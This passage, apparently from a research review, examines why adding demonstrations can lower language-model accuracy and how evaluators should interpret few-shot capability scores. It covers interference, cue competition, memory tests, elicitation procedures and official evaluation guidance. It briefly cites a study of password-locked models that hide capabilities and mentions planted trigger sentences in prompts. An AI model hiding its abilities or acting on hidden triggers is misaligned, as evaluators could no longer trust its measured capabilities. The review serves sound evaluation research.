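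Blocking therefore seems to be real, but it depends on the signals and the procedure. A single failure to find it, in animals or in a language model, is weak evidence against it unless the two signals were clearly different and easy to notice.

### Predictions for added examples

If interference causes the harm, each example in a prompt competes with the right answer. The harm should grow as similar examples are added, and unrelated text of the same length should do much less harm. For the shop's model, 20 complaints about parcels and refunds should do more harm than 20 sentences about the weather. Many of the wrong answers should also come from the examples. The model would still have the ability, so a better reminder after the examples should restore much of the accuracy, as the words "wild flowers" did for people.

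If cue competition causes the harm, the harm should depend on a noticeable but misleading signal that the examples share. Suppose every billing complaint in the shop's prompt mentions an amount of money and no delivery complaint does. Both the amount and the complaint's meaning predict the right department. If the amount is easier to pick up, the model may learn mostly about the amount and send "The courier lost my £40 parcel" to billing.

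With the strengths in the overshadowing example, the amount would have a value of 0.80 and the meaning a value of 0.20. At the assumed learning speed, examples beyond the eighth would hardly change these values, so the harm should level off. A reminder after the examples should help little, because the model never learned enough about the meaning. A few delivery complaints that mention money should help much more, because they break the link between the amount and billing.

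An experiment could separate the two explanations by independently varying the number of similar complaints and whether amounts of money predict the department, with prompts matched for length. If interference is the cause, accuracy should fall as similar complaints are added, even when amounts appear equally often in both departments. If cue competition is the cause, accuracy should fall only when amounts predict the department, and only on queries where they point to the wrong one.

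## Memory tests given to language models, and whether they explain the harm

Researchers can test a language model's memory much as psychologists test a person's, by putting material in the prompt and asking about it at the end. Several groups have done this since 2024 and found clear interference, but their prompts differed from an ordinary set of correct demonstrations.

### Keeping track of a changing value

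Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the standard test of proactive interference. The prompt gives each of several categories a new value many times over, and the model must report the latest one. A short prompt of this kind could be:

```
Keep track of the latest value in each category: tools, landforms.

tools: plunger
landforms: valley
tools: ruler
landforms: plain
tools: hammer
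landforms: dune

What is the current value in each category?
```

The right answers are "hammer" and "dune", and the earlier values are the interfering material. The main experiment used 46 categories in random order, each with 3 to 400 values. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the number of values, n:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log₂(n)

The constants a and b depend on the model. Each doubling of n lowers accuracy by b points, so going from 3 values to 6 lowers it as much as going from 200 to 400. Larger models tended to decline more slowly. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category, but at the highest counts models increasingly gave values that did not appear in the prompt.

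More values also make the prompt longer. To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the list the same and changed how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but was right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46, a difference that length can't explain. But this control varies the number of questions, not the number of old values that compete with each answer.

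*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a better control, adding unrelated lines to keep the prompt length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value, and got worse as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and open models with about 70 billion parameters also made errors with 64 old values, but they correctly answered every 320-line prompt that had no old values. Prompt length therefore doesn't explain this proactive interference.

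The models still held the latest value when they answered with an old one. In a version of the test with conversations about preferences, Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's hidden state. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one, among 21 candidates, an average probability of 84.8%. The failure was in retrieval, as it mostly was for Loftus and Patterson's students. Shifting attention from the old values to the current one raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%.

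A simple calculation shows how old values could win. Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value gets c times as much attention as each of k old values, then

P(current value) = c/(c + k)

With c = 10, the probability is 91% with one old value, 50% with 10 and 14% with 64. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the probability follows an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle. Dilution of attention, which is a precise form of cue overload, would therefore be enough to produce something close to the decline that Wang and Sun measured.

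When Wang and Sun told the model to forget the earlier values, accuracy with 100 values per category improved by less than 10 points, and wrong answers then clustered around the place where the instruction stood. They got much better results by inserting a made-up question about the current values, with a made-up answer, before the last part of the list. With 150 values per category, Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well as it normally did with 30 to 45. The earlier values apparently did less harm once they looked like part of a finished task. Every demonstration is already a question followed by its answer, which is one reason to expect less interference from demonstrations than from a running list.

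The strongest models pass the simple version of the test. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even when it reasoned first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still fail on harder versions. Given logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final state directly. But following 2,048 dependent steps is also a long calculation, so these failures don't clearly show interference.

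### Older material against newer material

In people, learning something new usually disrupts older memories more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found the opposite in all 39 language models they compared. They gave the models lists like Wang and Sun's and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With 3 values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

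Each model received two combined scores, one for first values and one for latest values, each with a maximum of about 188. The average gap between the two scores was 69.5 points, or 1.73 standard deviations of the gap across models (Cohen's d). The gap varied greatly between models. OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has more influence because every later token can attend to it. Guo and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. When models in their test answered wrongly, they tended to give the more recent of the old values, and all seven of GPT-4o's errors were one of the two most recent old values.

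Some of the gap may also come from the test itself. The longest lists contained 13,800 entries, or more than 41,000 tokens at three tokens per entry. Chattaraj and Raj mention a model with a 32,000-token limit, which could not have processed such a list in full. If the software cut off the end of the prompt, it would have removed the latest values and kept the first ones. In 42.5% of the errors on latest values, the models gave no value.

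Experiments on demonstrations show no consistent advantage for early text either. Edited film reviews hurt Llama-3.1-8B most when they came at the start of the prompt, but in Liu's dog-and-cat test, a single example with the other label had an effect only when it was near the query.

### Facts that share a concept

Two groups gave language models versions of Anderson's test, in which people were slower to recognise a fact when they knew more facts about the same person or place. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reused the original arrangement of 26 sentences about people and places. It measured the probability the model assigned to the words "present" and "absent", where Anderson had measured response time.

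When a sentence was not in the list, two models, Mistral and SOLAR, gave the correct answer "absent" a lower probability as the list contained more facts about the person. The number of facts had no significant effect for sentences that were in the list. Roberts and colleagues caution that the effect may be too weak to cause actual errors.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of objects and their locations, then asked it whether test pairs came from the list. As the number of pairs per object rose from 1 to 20, the model kept recognising the listed pairs (97.0% at 1 and 98.8% at 20), but the rate at which it wrongly accepted new combinations of listed objects and locations rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

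The last figure is hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues describe 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which allow only 400 different pairs. The list at the highest level contained 400 pairs, so no new combinations should have been left to test. The rise began at three pairs per object, a level without this problem.

Longer prompts led to the same kind of error. The model answered all the questions in one conversation, and as the prompt grew, the share of new combinations it accepted rose from 12.7% to 64.9%. This makes it harder to attribute such errors to interference in tests that don't control for prompt length.

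Cao and colleagues tested several other memory effects. Longer lists lowered accuracy, as they often do in people. Repeating one fact up to four extra times did not significantly reduce recognition of the others. GPT-4.1 wrongly recognised 11.4% of unseen words that were closely related to a studied list, compared with 5.3% of other unseen words. A word's position in a 12-word list made no difference, because the model recognised every studied word.

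In both versions of Anderson's test, competing facts did not make the model lose the facts it had read. The closest equivalent in a few-shot prompt would be a model that applies one example's answer or method to a question it doesn't fit.

### Blocking in simple forms of attention

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that whether an attention layer can produce cue competition depends on how it stores associations. Standard attention looks back at all the earlier tokens. Linear attention is a cheaper alternative that keeps a running table of associations, S. Each new token adds an association between a key k, which works like a signal, and a value v, which works like the outcome. The simplest version only adds:

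S ← S + kᵀv

Another version, called DeltaNet, corrects its errors:

S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

kS is the memory's current prediction for this key, so v − kS is the prediction error. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule in different notation, with β as the learning rate.

Kamin's experiment with the light and the sound can be run on both. Qiao measures blocking by dividing the response to the sound after training with the light by the response in the control group, then subtracting the result from 1. A value of 0 means no blocking, and 1 means that the memory learned nothing about the sound.

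The additive memory scores exactly 0, because each pairing strengthens the sound by the same amount whatever the light already predicts. The error-correcting memory scores 1 − (1 − β)ᵖ after p trials with the light alone, which is 0.94 when β = 0.3 and p = 8. The animal example with the same settings gives the same score, since the sound ended at 0.03 instead of 0.50.

These values follow from the equations, but a trained network can also learn its own ways to encode signals. Qiao trained small networks on random associations and then gave them the blocking test. Blocking was much weaker, at 0.084 with error correction and 0.002 with the additive rule. The difference between the two rules survived training, but most of the effect did not. (The trained networks needed a different measure of response, so the sizes are not strictly comparable.)

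Standard attention matches neither rule. It divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens, and Qiao found essentially no blocking or overshadowing in it. But Qiao tested networks with one or two layers on artificial tasks. In a full language model, later layers could compare an example's answer with what earlier layers predicted, which might amount to error correction.

None of these memory studies gave a blocking test to a full-sized language model, but one would be easy to write. The prompt could show eight complaints with the invented code K7, then eight with both K7 and a second code, M2, all sent to billing. The query would contain only M2. In a control prompt, the first eight complaints would have an unrelated code instead of K7. If blocking occurred, the model would be less likely to answer "billing" after the first prompt than after the control.

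### Conflicting answers and compatible ones

The updating test attaches many answers to one cue, and all but the last are out of date. Correct demonstrations don't conflict in this way. The complaint about a card charged twice is labeled billing, the one about a misdelivered order is labeled delivery, and both labels stay correct however many examples follow. Strong interference on the updating test therefore doesn't imply that correct demonstrations interfere with each other.

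Real conflict between demonstrations does cause harm. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four models tasks that they could solve only with examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. All four models performed these tasks reliably when every example was correct, but changing one example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. Accuracy was still lower when the models saw seven correct examples and one wrong one. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the new errors by Qwen3-4B followed the rule in the wrong example.

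Correct examples could still compete if the model relies on a cue that they share. In the shop's prompt, the word "Department:" comes before every answer. Each complaint has only one answer, but if the model uses "Department:" as its cue, that cue has several, and each new example adds to the overload. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, match text in this way.

This makes interference from correct demonstrations possible, but it is also open to Gardiner's objection that cue overload can become circular. To avoid this, researchers need to specify the cue beforehand and show that changing it changes the harm.

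### How the predictions compare with the results

If interference is the cause, examples resembling the query should do the most harm. The evidence is mixed. In the software-requirements test, the closest matches came first, and most models improved with these, then declined as less similar examples followed. Accuracy also rose well above the zero-shot score when the example was a close variant of a mathematics problem, solvable by the same method.

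Ministral did much worse after three similar worked solutions than after three random ones, but the similar ones were longer, which could also explain the difference. The combination of similar wording and a different method may cause the harm, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

If similar examples interfere with each other, adding more should do more harm. Qwen2.5-72B's decline on HellaSwag between 128 and 1,024 examples fits this prediction, but the same model improved at turning calendar requests into programs, even though those examples also resembled each other. Interference might occur in both tasks but be outweighed by new information in the second. To test that, researchers would have to measure the benefit and the harm separately.

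The errors fit interference better. After seeing three similar solutions, Ministral answered one of the examples instead of the new problem in almost two thirds of its responses, although it could solve most of the problems without examples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with R1 solutions, removing the examples before the final answer recovered part of the lost performance, as we would expect if the examples were blocking retrieval.

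Cue competition predicts harm only where a signal shared by the examples points to the wrong answer. The experiments with edited film reviews and word overlap mostly showed this pattern. A few counterexamples also helped Qwen2.5-32B greatly, although they barely helped Llama-2-7B. But the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the models may have picked up a rule the examples supported without learning any less about the correct one.

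The experiment with planted triggers roughly tests this difference. If the trigger sentence had reduced how much the models learned about the reviews' meaning, accuracy should also have fallen on reviews without the trigger, but it hardly changed. This counts against cue competition, but not decisively, because the models had already learned in training to recognise positive reviews and had little to learn from four examples. Cue competition also explains late declines poorly, because at the learning speed assumed earlier, the harm should level off after about eight examples, not appear between 128 and 1,024.

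### Rival explanations

Each of the other explanations accounts for some results and fails on others:

| Explanation | A result that supports it | A result it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy even when it could not attend to the filler | Edited reviews did far more harm than irrelevant facts in the same number of examples |
| Copying | Ministral often answered an example instead of the query | Ministral also did worse on the responses that addressed the query |
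| Wrong task inference | GPT-3.5 answered a question that it should have translated | Qwen2.5-72B declined on HellaSwag after many correct examples |
| Format errors | LLaMA-3.2-3B assigned several categories where one was required | Accuracy fell on HellaSwag although the model could give only permitted answers |

Copying is a type of wrong answer and interference is one possible cause of it, so the same error can involve both. A model might also copy because it misidentifies where the examples end.

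When the examples fit more than one rule, the best explanation is that the model infers the wrong task. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tested models on completing pairs, such as a country and a sport, using either examples that several rules could explain or examples that pointed to one rule. Models were more accurate with the unambiguous examples, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples increased from two to eight. The growing gap doesn't prove that the ambiguous examples did harm, because they may only have helped less.

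Interference is therefore a real weakness of language models, but it has not been shown to explain the harm from correct demonstrations. The evidence is strongest for long worked solutions, where models repeat answers or steps from the examples. The evidence for cue competition is weaker, since the misleading patterns have a simpler explanation and small networks with standard attention show no blocking. Length and interference both remain possible explanations for the late decline on HellaSwag. A control with 81,000 tokens of neutral text could help separate them, but nobody has run it.

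### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the examples' similarity, number and length independently. It would use problems that a model solves about 80% of the time without examples, each with a different numerical answer so that copied answers are easy to detect. For example, the query could be about a bakery that fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20.

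- A similar example has the same setting but needs a different method. The bakery fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and packs them in bags of 4, so it needs 9 bags.
- An unrelated example shares neither the setting nor the method. A 45-metre rope cut into 3 equal pieces gives pieces of 15 metres.

Each prompt would contain 1, 4 or 16 examples of one kind, each about 200 tokens long. Neutral prose before the examples would bring the total to either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens. With two kinds of examples, that makes 12 combinations. Three more prompts would serve as controls, one with no added text and two with only neutral prose, at 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

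The model would answer the same 1,000 questions with all 15 prompts, and the researchers would repeat this with several random sets of examples. Larger sets would include the smaller ones. Each set would need examples solved by different methods, so that they don't all suggest the same wrong one. The researchers would need to score each answer twice, once requiring the specified format and once accepting a correct answer in any format.

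| Explanation | Similar or unrelated examples | From 1 to 16 examples at the same length | From 4,000 to 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Equal harm | No change | Accuracy falls, even with prose alone |
| Interference between similar problems | Similar ones do more harm | Accuracy falls, mainly with similar examples | Little change |
| Copying regardless of content | Equal harm | Accuracy falls and more answers match an example | Little change |
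| Format errors | Equal harm | Only the strict score falls | Only the strict score may fall |

Testing for wrong task inference requires another set of prompts in which all the similar examples use the same method, such as dividing the rolls into bags. If wrong task inference is the cause, these prompts should do more harm than the mixed ones, and the model should typically err by applying that method to the numbers in the query. An answer copied from an example would instead suggest interference or copying.

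Changing the answer labels would also test whether a shared cue is responsible. The original prompts would put the same word, "Answer:", before every answer. A second version would give each problem, including the query, its own label, such as "Answer to problem 7:". If the unique labels restored most of the accuracy, the repeated word was probably the overloaded cue. If they made no difference and similar examples still did more harm than dissimilar ones, the competition would more likely come from the content of the problems.

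## What few-shot results can show in capability evaluations

Evaluators have to interpret few-shot scores even though researchers haven't settled why extra examples sometimes make answers worse. For most of their purposes, the cause matters less than whether the model could have done better with a different prompt.

### Showing an ability and having one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions with the prompt it received. It possesses the capability if it would do so with at least one reasonable prompt.

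Let s(p) be the model's true success rate with prompt p. Its ability, in the second sense, is the highest value of s(p) over all reasonable prompts. For each of those prompts, then,

s(p) ≤ ability

Apart from sampling error, a model is at least as capable as any of its scores indicates, but no single score can rule out that it would do better with a different prompt. Ministral-3-8B, for instance, scored 26.5% on MATH500 with three similar worked solutions in its prompt and 87.5% with none.

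A larger test doesn't remove this asymmetry. Suppose a model fails all 100 questions with a few-shot prompt. Its true success rate with that prompt is probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 only about once in 20 tests. If it fails 1,000 out of 1,000, the limit drops to 0.3%. But both limits apply only to that prompt, and the model might answer most of the questions correctly without the examples.

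Success is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than failure, provided that it is reliable. The model has to score clearly above chance on questions it hasn't seen with their answers. Examples in the prompt also make success harder to interpret, because the model can copy from them or use them to learn the skill.

### When success shows less than it seems to

Copying can produce correct answers. If 70 of the shop's 100 test complaints belong to billing, a model that always repeats the last answer in the three-shot prompt, "billing", scores 70% without using the complaints' content. Copying also sometimes produced correct answers to open questions in the factual-recall test by Zhao and colleagues. An evaluator can check for this by separately scoring the questions whose answers don't appear in the prompt.

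A prompt can also supply the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single words from French to English. The prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not include a French–English dictionary, because that effectively provides the ability.

Demonstrations can fall anywhere between these two cases. As a prompt grows from three translated words to 30,000, it goes from showing the format of the answer to supplying a dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues offer only an informal definition, so evaluators have to decide where a prompt stops being reasonable. A practical test is to ask what the model still has to contribute. In the algebra experiments where addition came before multiplication, the examples supplied the unusual rule, leaving the model to do the arithmetic. A high score there would show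 a real ability to learn and apply a new rule, which is different from already knowing the rule.

For dangerous abilities, it also matters who could write the prompt. If a model produces a working attack only after reading solved cases from a specialist's private notes, the result shows what a specialist could do with the model, but a novice might fail. If the same cases are on a public website, anyone could paste them in, so the difference between specialist and novice matters little in practice.

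The table shows what different results support when the questions are new and the scores are well above chance.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Success without examples | The model has the ability |
| Success only with examples that show the answer format | The model has the ability but had to learn what the test wanted |
| Success only with examples that explain the method | The model can apply a method that the user supplies |
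| Success without examples and failure with them | The model has the ability, and the few-shot score is too low |
| Failure with every prompt | This amount of prompting did not bring out the ability |

### What published results reveal about prompts

Readers can apply these distinctions only if the evaluator describes the prompt, and published results often omit that description. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and checked whether each record contained the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the length limit and the reasoning setting. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

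Developers' own results had the least complete records. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the developers' records contained 0.0% of these settings and the outside groups' records contained 16.6%. Some of the data come from a volunteer-maintained repository, so the original publications may include some settings that the database lacks. Even so, someone comparing scores in such a collection usually can't tell whether the prompts contained the same examples, or any examples at all.

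Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different few-shot examples, length limits or scoring scripts could cause some of these gaps.

Written instructions can now do much of what examples once did to set the format of a model's answers, including in tests of dangerous knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, lists the instructions for each. The instruction for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, is to respond only with one of four letters. The instruction for GSM8K is to give a step-by-step solution.

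The WMDP instruction makes answers easy to score without giving the model examples to copy. But it leaves no room for reasoning in the visible answer, which could lower the score of a model that needs to write out intermediate steps. Removing examples from a prompt is therefore not enough to make a zero-shot score a good measure of ability.

Academic papers have a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that evaluate language models, many of them in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning mode was on, and 18.4% of full papers gave the test date. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

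These omissions matter because small losses can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a test each preserve 95% of a model's performance, the model shows 63% of it (0.95⁹), and if each preserves 90%, it shows 39%. They caution that real features interact, so the losses don't simply multiply. Still, when an abstract reports that "AI" failed, the model tested may have been an older one, run with its reasoning off and a prompt that suited it badly.

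### Three examples in a physics test

Some evaluators still use few-shot prompts deliberately. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can analyse data from experiments on materials. The data are grids of numbers that record how strongly a material responds at each energy, and usually at each momentum. The benchmark has 38 kinds of question, each at five levels of noise or blurring, for a total of 190.

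Almost every question uses three examples. In one question, the prompt gives three grids with their Fermi energies (roughly, the highest energy that electrons in the material occupy at very low temperature) and a fourth grid without one. The model must work out a method from the solved cases and apply it to the fourth. Wong and colleagues chose this design so that scores would depend on the model rather than on the evaluator's skill at writing instructions.

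The design reduces the influence of wording, since a few hundred tokens of instructions accompany about 100,000 tokens of examples. But it shifts some of that influence to the examples. Someone still has to choose which three spectra to show, and a different three might give a different score.

In preliminary tests, the models sometimes repeated the answers of the examples instead of analysing the new data. Wong and colleagues therefore made sure that the right answer never matched an example's answer. The scoring rule makes copying almost worthless in that case. A numerical answer x receives

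score = γ² / [(x − x₀)² + γ²]

where x₀ is the correct answer and γ is the tolerance, which is 0.003 electronvolts for energies. Suppose one example has a Fermi energy of 8.01 electronvolts and the correct answer to the query is 8.04. A model that copies 8.01 is off by ten times the tolerance, so it scores 1/(100 + 1), or about 0.01 out of 1.

This change stops copying from inflating the score, but models can still copy. A model that could have analysed the spectrum still gets almost nothing if it repeats an example. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can do this kind of analysis than a low score is that it can't. Wong and colleagues have published the models' responses, so other researchers could count how many match an example and calculate the score for the rest.

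The experiment could not test the number of examples separately. The prompts were already so long that adding a fourth or fifth spectrum would have required coarser data or an even longer prompt, and either could change the score by itself.

Another part of the study shows how much a score can depend on the set-up. When models had to answer directly from the numbers in the prompt, the best of them averaged 0.34. When they could write and run Python code to analyse the numbers, the highest average rose to 0.46, about the same as the 0.45 achieved by a graduate student's hand-written program. An evaluator who ran only the direct version might have concluded that no current model could match the student's program.

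### What official guidance recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which gives guidance on automated tests, treats elicitation as an experiment in which evaluators change prompts and settings, observe the effect and record each attempt, including those they discard. The guidance comes from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, and the AI Security Institute announced it on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

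The Network's most useful recommendation for few-shot tests is to divide the questions into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 questions, which evaluators use to read responses closely and find obvious problems.
- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically the other 20% to 30%, which they use only once, for the final result.

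The Network calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also warns that when a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, the number of attempts affects the score.

None of this advice mentions demonstrations, and the glossary lists "example" as another name for a test question. An evaluator could follow the recommendations by rewording the instruction many times while keeping the same five solved examples in every prompt. The three-way split also doesn't specify where solved examples should come from. They need a separate source, because a demonstration taken from the evaluation set would reveal the answer to a test question.

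The split would leave few evaluation questions on several tests discussed earlier. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so its evaluation set would contain about 40 to 59. At 60% accuracy, the standard error would be 6 to 8 percentage points, too large to detect most of the declines researchers have reported. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so its evaluation set would contain only 6 to 9. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

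The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft on the same subject, NIST AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft bases test design on four principles: comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. In a passage quoted in the comment, NIST warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, although these can change the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, adds that the draft recommends using confidence intervals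 or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test measured.

The warning about prompt format applies to few-shot tests, since a confidence interval based on the questions doesn't account for the choice of examples. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to go further and routinely test reworded instructions. In their study of 14 models, AI agents that coped well with technical faults often failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Neither their comment nor NIST's announcement discusses demonstrations.

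On 24 November, NIST opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model's help improves what people can do, compared with, for instance, an internet search. Uplift studies are better than benchmarks for finding out whether novices could write the examples a model needs.

### Two ways to inflate a score

Testing several prompts protects against a score that is too low, but it can produce one that is too high. Suppose an evaluator tries five settings, such as 0, 1, 4, 8 and 16 examples, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with each of them. On 100 questions, the standard error is

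√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Some settings will score above 60% by luck and others below. If the five scores are independent, the highest is on average 1.163 standard errors above the true value. The evaluator who reports the best setting will therefore report, on average,

60% + 1.163 × 4.9 points ≈ 65.7%.

The extra 5.7 points come entirely from choosing the winner after seeing the scores. The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of questions:

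| Settings tried | Average best score, 100 questions | Average best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 62.9% |

All the settings are usually tested on the same questions, so an easy set raises every score, and the scores differ less than they would on separate sets. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.75, the bias from picking the best score halves, and the best of five scores averages 62.8% on 100 questions.

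Running the winning prompt on new questions removes the bias. In this case, its score would fall back to about 60%. A setting that really is better should keep most of its advantage. The Network has a separate evaluation set for this reason, which applies equally to choosing five good examples and choosing an instruction.

A different error arises when an evaluator combines the answers from several prompts and counts a question as solved if any of them is right. Consider a multiple-choice test with four options and a model that knows nothing and guesses each time. One guess is wrong with probability 0.75. Five independent guesses are all wrong with probability 0.75⁵, so the share of questions that the model appears to solve is

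1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.763, or about 76%.

A model that knows the answer to half of the questions and guesses the rest would score 88% by the same rule. With one attempt per question, the two models would score 25% and 62.5%. The rule therefore makes ignorance look like competence and also hides most of the difference between the models. (Chen and colleagues' score for "positive" examples had the same flaw.)

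Taking the most frequent of the five answers avoids this problem. Pure guesses would still be right only 25% of the time, since no option has an advantage.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A person who wants to break into a computer can run five programs and see whether one works. If each program independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%, which is the relevant figure for the risk. Five different answers to a multiple-choice question don't help a user who can't tell which is right.

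### The case for one fixed prompt

Even if prompts matter this much, using a single published prompt lets others repeat the test and follow progress from one model to the next. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of running such tests, lists models' sensitivity to the set-up and the difficulty of comparing methods properly among the main problems.

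A fixed prompt also limits how much the evaluator's effort affects scores. If a developer spent weeks finding good examples for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the gap between the models' scores would partly reflect the difference in effort. Committing to one prompt in advance also prevents evaluators from trying many and reporting only the luckiest result.

The number of tokens required can also limit how many sets of examples evaluators test. In CME-SpectrumBench, one pass through the 190 questions requires about 19 million tokens of examples, so testing five sets would take about 95 million for each model, before any repeated runs. A small outside group may have to choose between testing one model thoroughly and testing several with only one set of examples.

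The same few-shot prompt can affect models' scores very differently. Even with three randomly chosen worked solutions instead of similar ones, Ministral's MATH500 score fell by 19 points, to 68.1%, while Gemma 4's rose by 10. Adding examples can also change which model ranks first. Giving every model the same prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the test measures each model's ability equally well.

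The Network resolves part of this by separating how models produce answers from how evaluators score them. It recommends always scoring every model by the same criteria. Whether the prompt should also stay the same depends on the purpose of the test. A company that will run one prompt on whichever model it buys should test with that prompt. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with an attack should use the prompt that works best for that model.

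Evaluators can keep scores largely comparable by using the same prompt search for every model instead of the same prompt. Each model would get the same candidate prompts, tuning questions and computing budget, and the evaluator would choose each model's best prompt by the same rule. If evaluators also reported each model's score with a common zero-shot prompt, readers could compare models directly and see how much the search added.

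### A procedure for tests with examples

Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions and a separate collection of solved examples. Five questions could serve for exploration, 350 for tuning and 145 for the final result. The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the plan. It should state the ability in question, the prompts to compare, the rule for choosing among them and the scoring method. Carro (2026) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance in this way, which makes it harder to change the rule after seeing the scores.

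2. Start without examples. The zero-shot prompt should describe the task and the answer format clearly, and the model should have its normal reasoning settings and enough room to answer. Otherwise, examples may appear to help only because they repair a bad instruction.

3. Vary the number and choice of examples. With 1, 4 and 16 examples and five random sets at each number, there are 15 few-shot prompts. The larger sets should contain the smaller ones. At least some sets should cover different methods and answers, so that the examples don't all suggest the same shortcut.

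4. Add neutral text of the same length. One such prompt for each number of examples makes three more, for a total of 19 with the zero-shot prompt. Running all of them on the tuning questions takes 6,650 responses.

5. Check the format and look for copying. The evaluator should score each response once by the strict format and once by accepting the right answer in any form, then count the wrong answers that match an example. Reading a sample of failures is also necessary, since a script that looks only for copied answers will miss copied methods.

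6. Choose on the tuning questions and report on the others. The evaluator picks the best prompt, then runs it and the zero-shot prompt once on the 145 remaining questions. A paired test can show whether the difference between the two is larger than chance would explain.

7. Publish every setting. The report should include the full prompts, the source and order of the examples, all 19 tuning scores and both final scores, with the answers to each question if the content is safe to release.

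If the comparison with neutral text suggests that the content of the examples makes answers worse, the evaluator can leave the examples out. They may still be worth testing on another model, because their effects differ between models.

With 145 final questions and 60% accuracy, the standard error of each score is about 4 points. If that is too imprecise, the evaluator can split the 495 questions left after exploration into two halves and score each half with the prompt that did best on the other. Averaging the two results uses all 495 questions without testing any prompt on the questions that selected it. A different prompt may do best on each half, so the average measures how well the search works, not how good any one prompt is.

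The tuning questions also have to resemble the final ones, because an example order that works well on one test may not help on another, as Li and colleagues found. An evaluator who tunes on easy questions and reports results on hard ones would avoid the selection bias but could still choose a poor prompt.

A group that can't run 19 prompts could run three: a zero-shot prompt, one with an ordinary set of examples, and one with neutral text as long as those examples. This would reveal a large loss like Ministral's, though it would not find the best prompt.

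### Fine-tuning as a further check

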